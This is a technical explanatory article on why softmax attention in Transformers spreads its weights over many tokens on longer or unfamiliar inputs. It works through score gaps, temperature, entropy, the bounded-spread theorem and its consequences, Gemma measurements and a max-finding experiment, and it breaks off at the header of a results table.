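# Why softmax attention spreads out under distribution shift

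## How attention turns scores into weights, and what distribution shift changes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network design, for machine translation. The Transformer is now the standard design for large language models, and researchers also apply it to images and records of events. Its central operation, attention, combines information from different places in the input. For each place, a function called softmax assigns a weight to every part of the input the network can draw on, and these weights add up to 1. The network then takes the weighted average of those parts.

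The attention weights have a fixed total, so more weight on one part of the input means less on the others. On familiar inputs, a trained Transformer can put most of the weight on the few parts that matter. On inputs unlike its training data, the weight sometimes spreads over many parts (called dispersion), so the useful parts have less influence on the result. How often this happens and whether it explains why Transformers make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs are separate questions, but both depend on how the weights are calculated.

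### From tokens to scores

A Transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word; in other inputs, it can be a patch of an image or a past event. The network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and an attention layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. To update a token's vector, the network compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens it can draw on, and these comparisons determine how much of each token's value goes into the update.

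The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Vaswani and colleagues then divide by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key. The outcome is the token's score, which many papers call a logit:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

With a query of (2, 2, 0, 0) and a key of (2, 2, 1, 0), the dot product is 8, and dividing by √4 = 2 gives a score of 4. The division keeps scores from growing as the vectors have more entries. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_k, the number of entries in each vector. The original model had 64 entries per key, so its dot products would typically be about 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where its gradients, the signals that drive training,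 become extremely small.

### From scores to weights

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

Here a_i is the attention weight of token i, and T is the temperature, which divides all the scores before softmax. Standard attention uses T = 1.

Suppose a query is meant to retrieve a city's name from four tokens, "Oslo", "Ana", "lives" and "in", whose scores are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 67.4, gives weights of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged, while the gap of 2 between "Oslo" and "Ana" gives "Oslo" e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of "Ana". Every token with a finite score, even "in", gets a weight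 above zero.

The layer then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. In a real model, the values are vectors, but if they were the single numbers 10, 2, 0 and 0, the output would be 0.81 × 10 + 0.11 × 2 ≈ 8.3. This is close to the value of "Oslo", which has most of the weight, but slightly lower because the other tokens have some weight too.

A Transformer runs several copies of this operation in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads per attention layer and six layers in each of its two halves. The weights that one head computes for one query form an attention row. Models that generate text also mask later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so no token draws on what comes after it. The last token's row still covers the whole input, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size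 Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models' predictions depend on that token.

### Temperature, entropy and the effective number of tokens

Lowering the temperature sharpens a row. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token takes all the weight; as T grows, the weights approach equality. To compare rows, researchers need one number for how far the weight has spread, and the usual choice is the Shannon entropy of the row:

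$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

The entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight. It is highest when all n tokens have equal weight, where it equals ln n. For example, four equal weights give an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Entropy is easier to read after exponentiation. The quantity exp(H) is the effective number of tokens, the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. The "Oslo" row has H ≈ 0.67 and exp(H) ≈ 2.0, so its weight is about as spread out as if two tokens shared it equally. The same four scores at other temperatures give:

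| Temperature | Weights (Oslo, Ana, lives, in) | Output | Entropy | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.002, 0.002 | 9.8 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 | 8.3 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.12, 0.12 | 5.9 | 1.17 | 3.2 |
| towards infinity | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.39 | 4.0 |

Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every score gap. A network whose scores get closer together on unfamiliar inputs therefore behaves as it would at a higher temperature.

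Attention entropy varies widely among trained heads. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots heads from language models with long inputs. Some of these heads keep an entropy near zero, around 0.00001 or less, for every query, while in others it rises and falls from one query to the next.

A token's influence also depends on its value vector, since a large weight on a very short vector adds little to the output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) measures this effect in the language model LLaMA-8B, excluding the first token, which draws a disproportionate share of the weight. The average entropy was 2.61 for the attention weights and 2.27 for weights that also accounted for the size and direction of the value vectors, so influence was somewhat more concentrated than attention weight.

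### Tasks that need sharp attention and tasks that do not

Whether a flat row is harmful depends on the task. Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if a constant number of its inputs is enough to express its output, however many inputs there are. Finding a maximum is sharp because the answer equals one of the inputs, and so is looking up one fact in a document. An average is not sharp, since every input has weight 1/n. In the "Oslo" row, equal weights would produce 3, the average of the four values, but the lookup needs something close to 10.

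An attention head can average its inputs by weighting them equally, which it does when its query and key matrices are zero, because every score is then 0. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, describe how such a head returns the fraction of tokens with some property, which is enough to decide whether most bits in a string are 1. Some heads in trained models come close to this. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found heads in BERT, an early Transformer language model, that typically put at most 10 percent of their weight on any one word, and whose output is roughly an unordered blend of the whole sentence. In BERT's last layer, the attention weights of the special marker at the start of the input had an average entropy of 3.89, equivalent to about 49 equally weighted tokens. The marker may attend this broadly because BERT's training used its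 vector to judge whether one passage follows another.

Lookup can require an exponentially wider network when attention weights are equal. Altabaa and colleagues prove this for a family of retrieval tasks with a size parameter m. One softmax head solves the task with a width (the length of the network's vectors) proportional to m, while a Transformer restricted to equal weights needs a width that grows roughly as 2^m/m, at fixed depth and numerical precision.

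They trained small Transformers on inputs of up to 32 tokens and tested them on up to 256. The majority task carried over to the longer inputs. A simple lookup, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of a token and returns what followed it, carried over in only 5 of 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding (the scheme that marks each token's place in the sequence). Veličković and colleagues saw a much steeper fall in accuracy on a sharp task at more extreme lengths. Their one-head model, which learned to find the maximum of up to 16 items, was right 98.6 percent of the time at 16 items and 12.4 percent at 16,384.

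Whether a task needs sharp or averaging attention doesn't fully predict whether a model will fail on longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues also tested pretrained language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. These had some success on the majority task at short lengths but failed as the inputs grew, even though majority needs no sharp attention. Attention that is too sharp can also hurt performance. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replace softmax with a function that can give tokens exactly zero weight, and they warn that with fixed settings it may discard too much when many tokens are relevant.

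### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives later. For decades, researchers mostly avoided the issue by randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) reviews 449 papers that test generalisation in language-processing models, and describes many failures in models with excellent scores on random splits. Four kinds of shift matter for attention.

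Inputs can get longer, for example from 32 tokens to 256, even if their content is familiar. Length affects softmax directly because more tokens share the same total weight, so the weights can flatten even if the scores keep the same range. Longer inputs also place tokens at positions that didn't occur in training, so a failure on them can have a cause unrelated to dispersion.

Distribution shift can change an input's content without changing its length. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of a machine translation system that works on standard text and then has to handle noisy posts from an internet platform. When the length stays the same, softmax divides the weight among no more tokens than before, so if attention flattens, the scores must have changed.

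Familiar tokens can also appear in an unfamiliar structure. For example, a model that has learned to match brackets nested at most four deep may get a string nested ten deep. In practice, structure and length tend to change together. When Altabaa and colleagues put no limit on nesting depth, longer strings could also nest deeper. With a single type of bracket, only one of the 27 configurations generalized from length 32 to length 256, and it did so in only one training run out of five.

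Finally, the world can change after the training data is collected. Researchers test for this by training language models on text from one period and evaluating them on text from another, or by splitting a record of events by date. *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses date splits for networks of interactions that change over time.

For all four, it also matters whether the relation between an input and its correct answer changes. In covariate shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes as the best-known case, only the inputs change. For example, the rule for finding the maximum of a list stays the same when the list gets longer. Drift over time often changes the relation itself. A model that has learned which legislators vote together could put its weight on exactly the right past votes after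 an election and still predict badly, because the alliances have changed. Repairing attention alone would not help there.

### The chain from shift to error

Zhang and colleagues set out the dispersion account of these failures as a hypothesis about standard softmax attention. It is a chain of four claims:

1. Distribution shift weakens score contrast, meaning that the scores separate the important tokens from the rest less well than they did in training.
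2. Softmax turns the smaller score gaps into flatter weights.
3. The important tokens lose mass: the sum of their attention weights falls.
4. Predictions get worse, because the layers that follow can no longer reliably pick out the useful signal.

These claims need different kinds of support. Softmax flattens a row whenever all its gaps shrink in proportion, which is a mathematical fact. Veličković and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for temperature, that lowering it always lowers the entropy. Whether shift shrinks the gaps is an empirical question about trained networks, and the answer may depend on the kind of shift. Unfamiliar inputs might also widen some gaps and concentrate attention, possibly on the wrong token. Longer inputs can spread attention even if the gaps stay the same, so the argument for length can start at the second claim.

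A flatter row also doesn't always take weight from the important tokens. Suppose the query had needed the person's name. "Ana" would then be the important token, and "Oslo" would be a distractor, a token that competes for weight without carrying the needed information. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would lift the weight on "Ana" from 0.11 to 0.20. When a wrong token has the highest score, as "Oslo" does here, the row is misranked, and sharpening it would lower the weight on "Ana" further. Entropy is the same whether "Ana" or "Oslo" is the important token, because it depends only on the weights and not on which tokens receive them. Testing the third claim therefore requires identifying the important tokens without using the attention weights.

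The last claim, that flatter attention causes the drop in accuracy, is the hardest to establish. The shift could flatten attention and separately cause errors in another part of the network. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an experiment that changes the attention weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

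## What happens to the weights when score gaps shrink

Smaller score gaps lead to flatter weights in every softmax attention head, however it was trained. This follows from the formula. Dividing its top and bottom by exp(s_i/T) gives

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\left(-(s_i - s_j)/T\right)}$$

The scores now appear only as differences, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change the weights. If every gap shrinks to a fraction c of its original size, the exponent becomes −c(s_i − s_j)/T, which equals −(s_i − s_j)/(T/c). Shrinking the gaps therefore gives the same weights as keeping the original scores and raising the temperature from T to T/c.

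Shrinking the score gaps is exactly equivalent to raising the softmax temperature only when all the gaps shrink by the same factor. A shift could also raise one distractor's score toward the important token's and leave the other scores unchanged, and no change of temperature would have the same effect on the weights.

### One important token among equal competitors

The simplest case has one important token and n − 1 competitors that all have the same score. Let D be the gap between them and set the temperature to 1. Measured from the competitors' level, the scores are D for the important token and 0 for the rest, so the exponentials are e^D and 1. The important token's weight is

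$$a = \frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}$$

With 20 tokens, a value of 10 for the important token and values of 0 for its competitors, this gives:

| Score gap D | Weight on the important token | Effective number of tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.5 |

Halving the gap from 8 to 4 moves about a quarter of the total weight off the important token, and halving it again moves almost half of the total. The weight is most sensitive to the gap when the weight is near 0.5. Lowering the gap from 8 to 7 reduces the weight by only 0.01, but lowering it from 4 to 3 reduces it by 0.23. If a head starts with a large gap, the gap can therefore shrink a lot before the weights change much.

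The number of competitors matters too. With 1,000 tokens, a gap of 4 gives the important token a weight of only 0.05. It still has about 55 times the weight of any single competitor, but the 999 competitors together have 0.95. Solving the formula for D gives the gap that a chosen weight requires:

$$D = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} + \ln(n-1)$$

A token gets half of the total weight when the gap is ln(n − 1), which is 2.94 for 20 tokens and 6.91 for 1,000. A gap of 4 gives a weight of 0.74 among 20 tokens, but the same weight among 1,000 tokens requires a gap of about 7.96. The increase of 3.96 is the same for every target weight, because it comes entirely from the ln(n − 1) term. That term has no upper limit, and Veličković and colleagues prove that the gaps between scores confined to a fixed range can't keep growing with it.

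### Several important tokens and unequal competitors

If k important tokens all have a score D above the other n − k, the mass on important tokens is

$$m = \frac{k\,e^D}{k\,e^D + n - k}$$

and the required gap is ln(m/(1 − m)) + ln((n − k)/k). What counts is the number of competitors per important token. Fifty important tokens among 1,000 have 19 competitors each, like one among 20, so a gap of 4 again gives a mass of 0.74. Their individual weights are small, at about 0.015, but a task that needs only their combined information loses nothing by this.

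Real scores are rarely equal. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a paper on how Transformers learn the rules of cellular automata from examples in their input, gives a bound for unequal scores. If the lowest-scoring important token is γ above the highest-scoring of N competitors, the competitors' total weight is at most N·e^(−γ). A gap of ln(N/ε) therefore keeps their total weight below ε. To hold 999 competitors to a total weight of 0.1, the bound gives a gap of 9.21, and the exact formula for equal competitors gives 9.10. A smaller gap would be enough if most competitors scored far below the highest-scoring one.

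A few close competitors can take more weight than many distant ones. Suppose that, in the row of 20 tokens with a gap of 4, one competitor's score rises from 0 to 3. The important token's weight falls from 0.74 to 0.59, and the close competitor gets 0.22, slightly more than the other 18 combined.

Hayase and Karakida (2026) generalize this in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. If N(t) is the number of tokens whose scores are within t of the highest, the critical value of 1/T is the largest value of ln N(t)/t over all t. As the number of tokens grows, values of 1/T far below this level leave the top two weights almost equal, while values far above it push the entropy towards zero. With equal competitors at a gap D, the critical temperature is D/ln n. For 20 tokens this is 1.34 at a gap of 4 and 0.67 at a gap of 2, so the standard temperature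 of 1 is on the sharp side in the first case and on the flat side in the second. The exception is a tie for the highest score, where none of the tied tokens can get more than half the weight at any temperature.

In language models, the number of tokens alone can be a poor guide to how much weight the important ones lose, because close competitors can add far more to the softmax denominator than distant ones. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) compares two kinds of distractor passage, those that resemble the passage containing the answer and those that don't. Their score gaps differed by 5.83 on average, so one token from a similar passage added about 340 times as much to the denominator as one from a dissimilar passage. The ratio was about 2,980 when similar passages were rarest and about 60 when they made up 90 percent of the distractors.

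### When the gaps are close to zero

For small gaps, simpler formulas describe the weights. Let s̄ be the mean score in the row. Subtracting it from every score changes no weight, and for small differences exp(s_i − s̄) is close to 1 + s_i − s̄. The differences from the mean add up to zero, so the denominator is close to n, and

$$a_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + s_i - \bar{s}\right)$$

Each token gets an equal share plus a small correction for how far its score is from the mean. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, derive the matching formula for the entropy:

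$$H \approx \ln n - \frac{v}{2}$$

Here v is the variance of the scores in the row. Both formulas assume a temperature of 1; at any other temperature T, the scores must first be divided by T. With 20 tokens and a gap of 0.2, the important token's approximate weight is 0.0595 and its exact weight is 0.0604. At a gap of 1, the approximation is already inaccurate, giving 0.098 when the exact weight is 0.125.

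The weights change in proportion to the gaps, but the entropy changes with the square of the gaps. At a gap of 0.2, the important token gets 21 percent more than an equal share of the weight, yet the entropy is only 0.001 below its maximum of about 3. Even at a gap of 1, where the token gets two and a half times an equal share, the effective number of tokens is still 19 out of 20. A head can therefore still distinguish between tokens when its entropy is close to the maximum.

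The same approximation gives the head's output:

$$\sum_i a_i v_i \approx \bar{v} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})\,v_i$$

Here v_i is the value of token i and v̄ is the unweighted average of the values. The second term is the covariance between scores and values, and it shrinks along with the gaps. When the gaps are zero, the head returns v̄ for any query.

For one important token among equal competitors, the output differs from the plain average by exactly (a − 1/n) times the difference between the important token's value and the competitors' mean value. In the table above, a gap of 1 gives an output of 0.5 + 0.075 × 10 ≈ 1.3, compared with a plain average of 0.5, so the signal is weak but still present.

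### When later layers could still read the signal

If the competitors' values are always zero, an output of 1.3 identifies the important token's value as well as an output of 10 does, as long as a later layer accounts for the scale. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) build a Transformer by hand that works this way. It decides whether a string of bits starts with 1. The attention head scores the first bit higher than the rest by a fixed gap c. The first bit's value is +½ for a 1 and −½ for a 0, and all other values are zero.

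The sign of the output is then right at any length, and the network was correct on every test string, up to length 1,000. Accuracy alone would not reveal the dispersion here, but the loss does. As the string gets longer, the output approaches zero and the predicted probability approaches ½, so the loss approaches 1 bit, the same as for random guessing.

Chiang and Cholak also consider a network in which every bit's value is +½ or −½. This is closer to what training might produce, because exact zeros are unlikely when word vectors start out random and carry through to every layer. The answer is guaranteed to be right only if c exceeds ln(n − 1), the gap at which the first bit has half the weight. With a smaller gap, enough opposing bits can outweigh it.

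How often the other tokens flip the sign of the output depends on how much their contributions cancel. If the other bits are random, they partly cancel. Among 20 tokens, this network would then get the sign wrong for about 3 percent of strings at a gap of 2 and about 32 percent at a gap of 1. Among 1,000 tokens, a gap of 4 gives the first bit only 0.05 of the weight, but the sign would be wrong for just 4 percent of strings. The typical size of the sum of n random bits grows with √n, so a gap somewhat above half of ln n gives the right answer in most cases. Distractors in real text may not cancel. If several passages support the same wrong answer, their contributions add up, and the important token may need a gap closer to ln(n − 1).

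Later layers could also amplify a weak signal through layer normalization, which rescales a token's vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. Chiang and Cholak prove that this can make the loss as small as desired at any length if the normalization divides by the exact standard deviation. Practical implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Once the signal is small compared with this constant, normalization no longer fully restores it, and in Chiang and Cholak's experiments the loss still rose towards 1 bit.

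Normalization also rescales the whole vector, so it enlarges the competitors' contributions along with the signal. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built Transformer components, avoids this by first clipping every entry of the vector to the same small size. It also describes a rounding method. If all values are 0 or 1 and an input has at most N tokens, a gap of ln(8N) keeps the output within ¼ of the correct value, so the next layer can round it. For 1,000 tokens, the gap is about 9.

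These methods have to get around a theorem Michael Hahn published in 2020, which shows that, under his assumptions, changing one input token changes a Transformer's output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) lists the ways around this limit: changing the temperature, rounding, normalizing without the added constant, using position vectors that grow without bound, or accepting a shrinking margin between yes and no outputs. These results show only that suitable parameters exist. Training may not find them, since learning to use strong signals doesn't require a network to learn to use weak ones.

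An experiment on trained language models suggests that the scale of the output matters. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept only the tokens with the highest weights at every head and layer, and measured how many the models needed to stay close to their original loss. Scaling the remaining weights back up to a total of 1 could reduce that number substantially. The same tokens were present either way, so some of the increase in loss came from the smaller output.

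### Misranking and attention sinks

The important token can have a low weight because of misranking rather than dispersion. In the earlier example of 20 tokens with scores of 4, 3 and eighteen zeros, the row is misranked if the important token is the one with score 3. At a temperature of 1, that token has a weight of 0.22. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces its weight to 0.12 because the distractor with score 4 gains weight. Raising the temperature to 2 also reduces its weight, to 0.15, because the eighteen tokens with score 0 gain weight.

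A small drop in temperature raises a token's weight if its score is above the row's attention-weighted average score. In this example the average is 3.01, so a temperature of 1 already gives the important token nearly its highest possible weight. A token with the single highest score is always above the average, so sharpening can repair dispersion as long as the ranking is right. Veličković and colleagues warn that training a model towards very large scores makes the wrong item more likely to score highest, in which case a temperature of zero lowers accuracy.

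Dispersion and misranking can also occur together. Mudarisov and colleagues tested language models on questions from BABILong, a benchmark that hides facts in unrelated text. They kept the supporting fact the same and increased the background text from zero to about 4,000 tokens. The added text reduced the attention mass on the fact's tokens and lowered their rank.

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of the weight without carrying useful information, often the first token of the input. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) connects sinks to the fact that softmax weights always sum to 1. Lowering all scores together doesn't change this total, so even a head that contributes almost nothing must distribute its full weight over real tokens. It can keep its contribution small by putting most of that weight on a token with a very short value vector.

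A sink makes a row look sharp. If a row of 20 tokens has a sink with score 6, an important token with score 4 and eighteen others with score 0, the sink gets 0.85 of the weight and the important token gets 0.11. The effective number of tokens is only 1.9, compared with 3.8 in the row without a sink. The important token still gets three quarters of the weight that doesn't go to the sink. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the sink makes the output smaller but hardly more mixed, whereas dispersion mixes in other tokens' values.

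### Entropy collapse and rank collapse

Entropy collapse is the opposite of dispersion. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) use the term for attention entropy that falls close to zero during training, which they found alongside oscillating or diverging loss. To test whether low entropy was a cause of this instability, they cut an image model's attention temperature to a tenth during training. Cutting it at epoch 10 brought the entropy close to zero and made training unstable. When they cut it at epoch 50 instead, the model recovered but ended up less accurate than an unmodified one.

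They also prove a lower limit on the entropy for scores of a given overall size. The row that reaches this limit has one token with a higher score than the others, which all score the same, like the row in the table. Once the gap is large, the row's entropy falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows. Very large score gaps therefore also cause problems, at least during training.

Rank collapse usually means the vectors of different tokens become nearly identical as they pass through the layers. Masumura and Taki (2025) observed this in a GPT-2 Medium model they trained from scratch in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*. In layers 12 and 24, the most common cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors was 1, meaning the two vectors pointed in the same direction.

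Dispersion can contribute to rank collapse, because a head with equal weights in every row adds the same average to every token. Rank collapse can also cause dispersion, since tokens with identical vectors have identical keys and therefore no score gaps. But each can occur alone. One row can be flat when the others are not, and a head that puts all its weight on the same token in every row gives every token the same output, even though the weights in each row have zero entropy. Hayase and Karakida instead define rank collapse as the weights in a row approaching equality, which is dispersion.

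### Two opposite uses of "dispersion"

Some papers apply the word "dispersion" to the scores instead of the weights, which nearly reverses its meaning. In *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025) define "semantic dispersion" as an upper limit, δ, on the difference between the highest and lowest score in a row. In a row of L tokens, no attention weight can exceed e^δ/L, so a larger semantic dispersion allows sharper attention. Similarly, Kim and colleagues call scores "over-dispersed" when their variance is large, and their entropy formula implies that a larger variance makes the weights less even. A reported fall in score dispersion may therefore mean that attention became more spread out.

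## Why more tokens flatten attention even when the scores keep their range

When all competitors have equal scores, the gap needed to keep an important token's weight constant grows with ln(n − 1). Veličković and colleagues prove that a standard Transformer cannot keep widening this gap indefinitely as inputs get longer. They show that the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest in one attention row, has a ceiling that does not depend on the input's length. Under such a ceiling, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows.

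### Why the spread has a ceiling

The theorem assumes that the model reads tokens from a finite vocabulary, its layers compute continuous functions, its temperature is a constant above zero, and the head attends to all n tokens.

A finite vocabulary has finitely many input vectors, so they all lie in a closed and bounded region. A feedforward layer applies a continuous function to each token's vector separately, and a continuous function maps a closed and bounded region onto another one. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of value vectors, and an average cannot be more extreme than the vectors that go into it, so these outputs are also bounded. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys therefore still lie in bounded regions, however many tokens the input has. Their dot products have a largest possible value M and a smallest possible value m, so their spread is at most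 δ = M − m.

The argument still holds for the most common ways of encoding a token's position, even though position encoding can add new vectors as the input grows. The wave-based position vectors of the original Transformer have entries between −1 and 1, and rotary encodings turn queries and keys without changing their length, so the scores stay bounded. ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to a token's distance, removes the limit on the range of scores because the scores of distant tokens can fall indefinitely. Its heads avoid dispersion by concentrating on nearby tokens, which doesn't help them find a fact far away. Heads that see only a fixed window of recent tokens also avoid dispersion but have the same limitation.

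Veličković and colleagues show that the spread of a head's scores is at most twice the product of four numbers: the largest factors by which the trained query and key matrices can stretch a vector, the length of the vector that produces the query, and the length of the longest token vector. Layer normalization limits the lengths of the vectors, so a head mostly has to enlarge its matrices to widen the spread. In a single-head model they trained, the spread and the matrices grew together.

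Once a head's attention weights are sharp at the training length, widening the gap between scores barely reduces the training loss, so training does little to widen it further. Suppose a head learns to put 0.99 of the weight on one of 16 items, and the other 15 have equal scores. The top score must then exceed the others by about 7.3. With 16,384 items, the same gap gives the top item a weight of 0.08.

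### From the ceiling to the weights

The proof needs one more step. The numerator of the softmax formula is at most exp(M/T), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/T). Dividing one by the other gives an upper limit on the weight, and swapping M and m gives a lower limit:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/T} \;\le\; a_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/T}$$

Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n. For any positive ε, every weight is below ε once n exceeds exp(δ/T)/ε. For example, with a spread of δ = 2 and a temperature of T = 1, no token among 1,000 can get more than 0.0074 of the weight.

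At a temperature of 1, the highest weight can remain e^δ times the lowest at any input length, so a head can still give the right token the most weight while that token's share shrinks toward zero. No weight can exceed e^δ/n, so the entropy is at least ln n − δ and the effective number of tokens is at least n/e^δ. A head whose scores have a fixed spread δ must therefore divide its attention among a number of tokens that grows in proportion to the input length.

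A group of k important tokens receives at most k·e^δ/n of the attention. This limit need not fall if k grows with n, as it does when the task is averaging over the whole input. The theorem is a problem for sharp tasks, where k stays constant as n grows.

The theorem also assumes a constant temperature. If 1/T grows as γ ln n for some constant γ, the upper limit becomes n^(γδ − 1), which does not fall as n grows if γδ ≥ 1. A model that lowers its temperature as the input gets longer can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion without changing its scores.

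### Why errors must follow

A vanishing weight is harmful only if the rest of the network cannot compensate for it. Veličković and colleagues add a corollary for a one-head network that must identify the highest-valued item type in a list. If type a ranks above type b, the right answer is a for a list with one a and n − 1 copies of b, and b for a list containing only copies of b.

For the mixed list, the head outputs

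$$a_1 f(a) + (1 - a_1) f(b)$$

where f(a) and f(b) are the value vectors and a₁ is the weight on the single a. For the other list, the output is f(b). As n grows, a₁ falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and the two outputs become the same number. The network then gives the same answer to both lists, so at least one answer is wrong. Slower decay would only postpone the failure. A weight that shrank like (log n)/n, which the theorem doesn't permit, would still end up below the machine's precision.

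The proof excludes networks for which f(b) lies exactly on the boundary between two answers. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network is one of these, because its competing tokens all have value zero and its answer changes at zero.

Rounding alone would cause errors only on very long lists. For a head whose spread never exceeded 5.69, the proof guarantees an error beyond about 38,000 items in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and beyond about 2.5 billion items in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A trained network would probably fail on much shorter lists, because its decision boundary lies between f(a) and f(b). If the boundary is halfway, the network needs half of the weight on a, and a spread of 5.69 cannot provide that for more than 297 items. Training on short lists does not push the boundary closer to f(b).

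### What residual connections change

Transformers add each token's previous vector back to the attention layer's output. This residual connection preserves the token's own information even when attention is flat. Without it, if attention dispersed completely in one layer of a BERT-style model, where every token attends to every other, all the token vectors would become identical. The scores in every later layer would then have a spread of zero, and those layers could only compute averages.

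Residual connections keep the token vectors different, so later layers can widen the score gaps again. Masking has a similar effect in models that generate text, because early tokens attend to only a few others. Veličković and colleagues therefore cannot link the length at which one layer disperses to the length at which the next one does. They still expect dispersion in one layer to reduce the spread in later layers and perhaps make them disperse sooner.

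Residual connections preserve information at each token but don't move it to other tokens. If the single a in the mixed list appears early in the input, its vector can keep the information through every layer. But a text-generating model predicts from the last token, which has to retrieve that information by attention. If all the heads that could retrieve it have dispersed, it never reaches the last token in usable form. Veličković and colleagues offer this argument as a sketch, not a full proof for deep networks. The argument is weaker if the a is the last token, because the residual connection then carries the information directly to the prediction.

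### How much the theorem constrains a real model

The length at which dispersion becomes a problem depends on the spread, so the theorem doesn't specify it. If only the largest numbers a computer can represent limited the spread, it could be too wide for the bound to be informative. Veličković and colleagues therefore measured the spread in two versions of Gemma, Google's family of open language models, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the spread averaged 5.69 across all heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In the larger Gemma 7B, it averaged 5.82 but ranged more widely, from 0.09 to 32.74.

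| Spread | Head | Highest possible weight among 4,000 tokens | Length at which the bound e^δ/n falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 | Gemma 2B, narrowest | 0.002 | 10 |
| 5.69 | Gemma 2B, average | 0.07 | 296 |
| 14.78 | Gemma 2B, widest | 0.998 | 2.6 million |
| 32.74 | Gemma 7B, widest | almost 1 | 170 trillion |

In this file, a head with the average spread can give any one token at most about 7 percent of the weight, and its effective number of tokens is at least 13. The bound does not limit a head with the widest spread in Gemma 2B until the input reaches millions of tokens. To give one of 4,000 tokens half of the weight, a head needs a spread of at least 8.3, which is above the average but well within the measured range.

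A model may need only a few sharp heads to look up a fact, so the average is weak evidence of whether it can. A wide spread doesn't prove that a head is sharp, because one token with a very low score widens the spread without sharpening attention. The wide spread may also come from an attention sink. These measurements cover only one file, while the ceiling in the theorem covers every possible input. A longer or more varied text might contain a higher top score or a lower bottom score.

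Veličković and colleagues also asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of sequences of varying length. They plotted the entropy of each head in the first block of layers and took the curves as evidence that dispersion occurs in a full Transformer. The theorem applies most directly in the first block, where queries and keys depend only on the tokens and their positions.

The entropy curves are weaker evidence than they may look, because they don't measure how much weight the largest number received. The largest possible entropy, ln n, rises with the number of tokens, n. If a head's scores keep the same distribution, its entropy rises by about 0.69 each time the number of tokens doubles, even if the head never played a part in finding the largest number. Heads in the first block are also unlikely to identify that number, because no earlier layer has compared the tokens with one another.

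### Finding the maximum of a longer list

To test this directly, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head, so that its attention weights would show which items it relied on. Each input is a set of items, each with one of ten classes and a priority drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has to report the class of the item with the highest priority. Small two-layer feedforward networks process the items before the attention head and the head's output after it. The query is a random number unrelated to the task.

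The network trained for 100,000 steps. Each step used 128 sets of the same size, and that size varied between steps from 5 to 16 items. Veličković and colleagues mixed the sizes to prepare the network for larger sets, and they penalized large parameters to limit overfitting. On sets of 16, the head concentrated its weight on the item with the highest priority. As the sets grew, the weights became closer to equal. The accuracies below are averages over ten training runs, and guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

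| Items | Accuracy | Expected gap between the top two priorities | Weight on the top item at a constant score gap of 7.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
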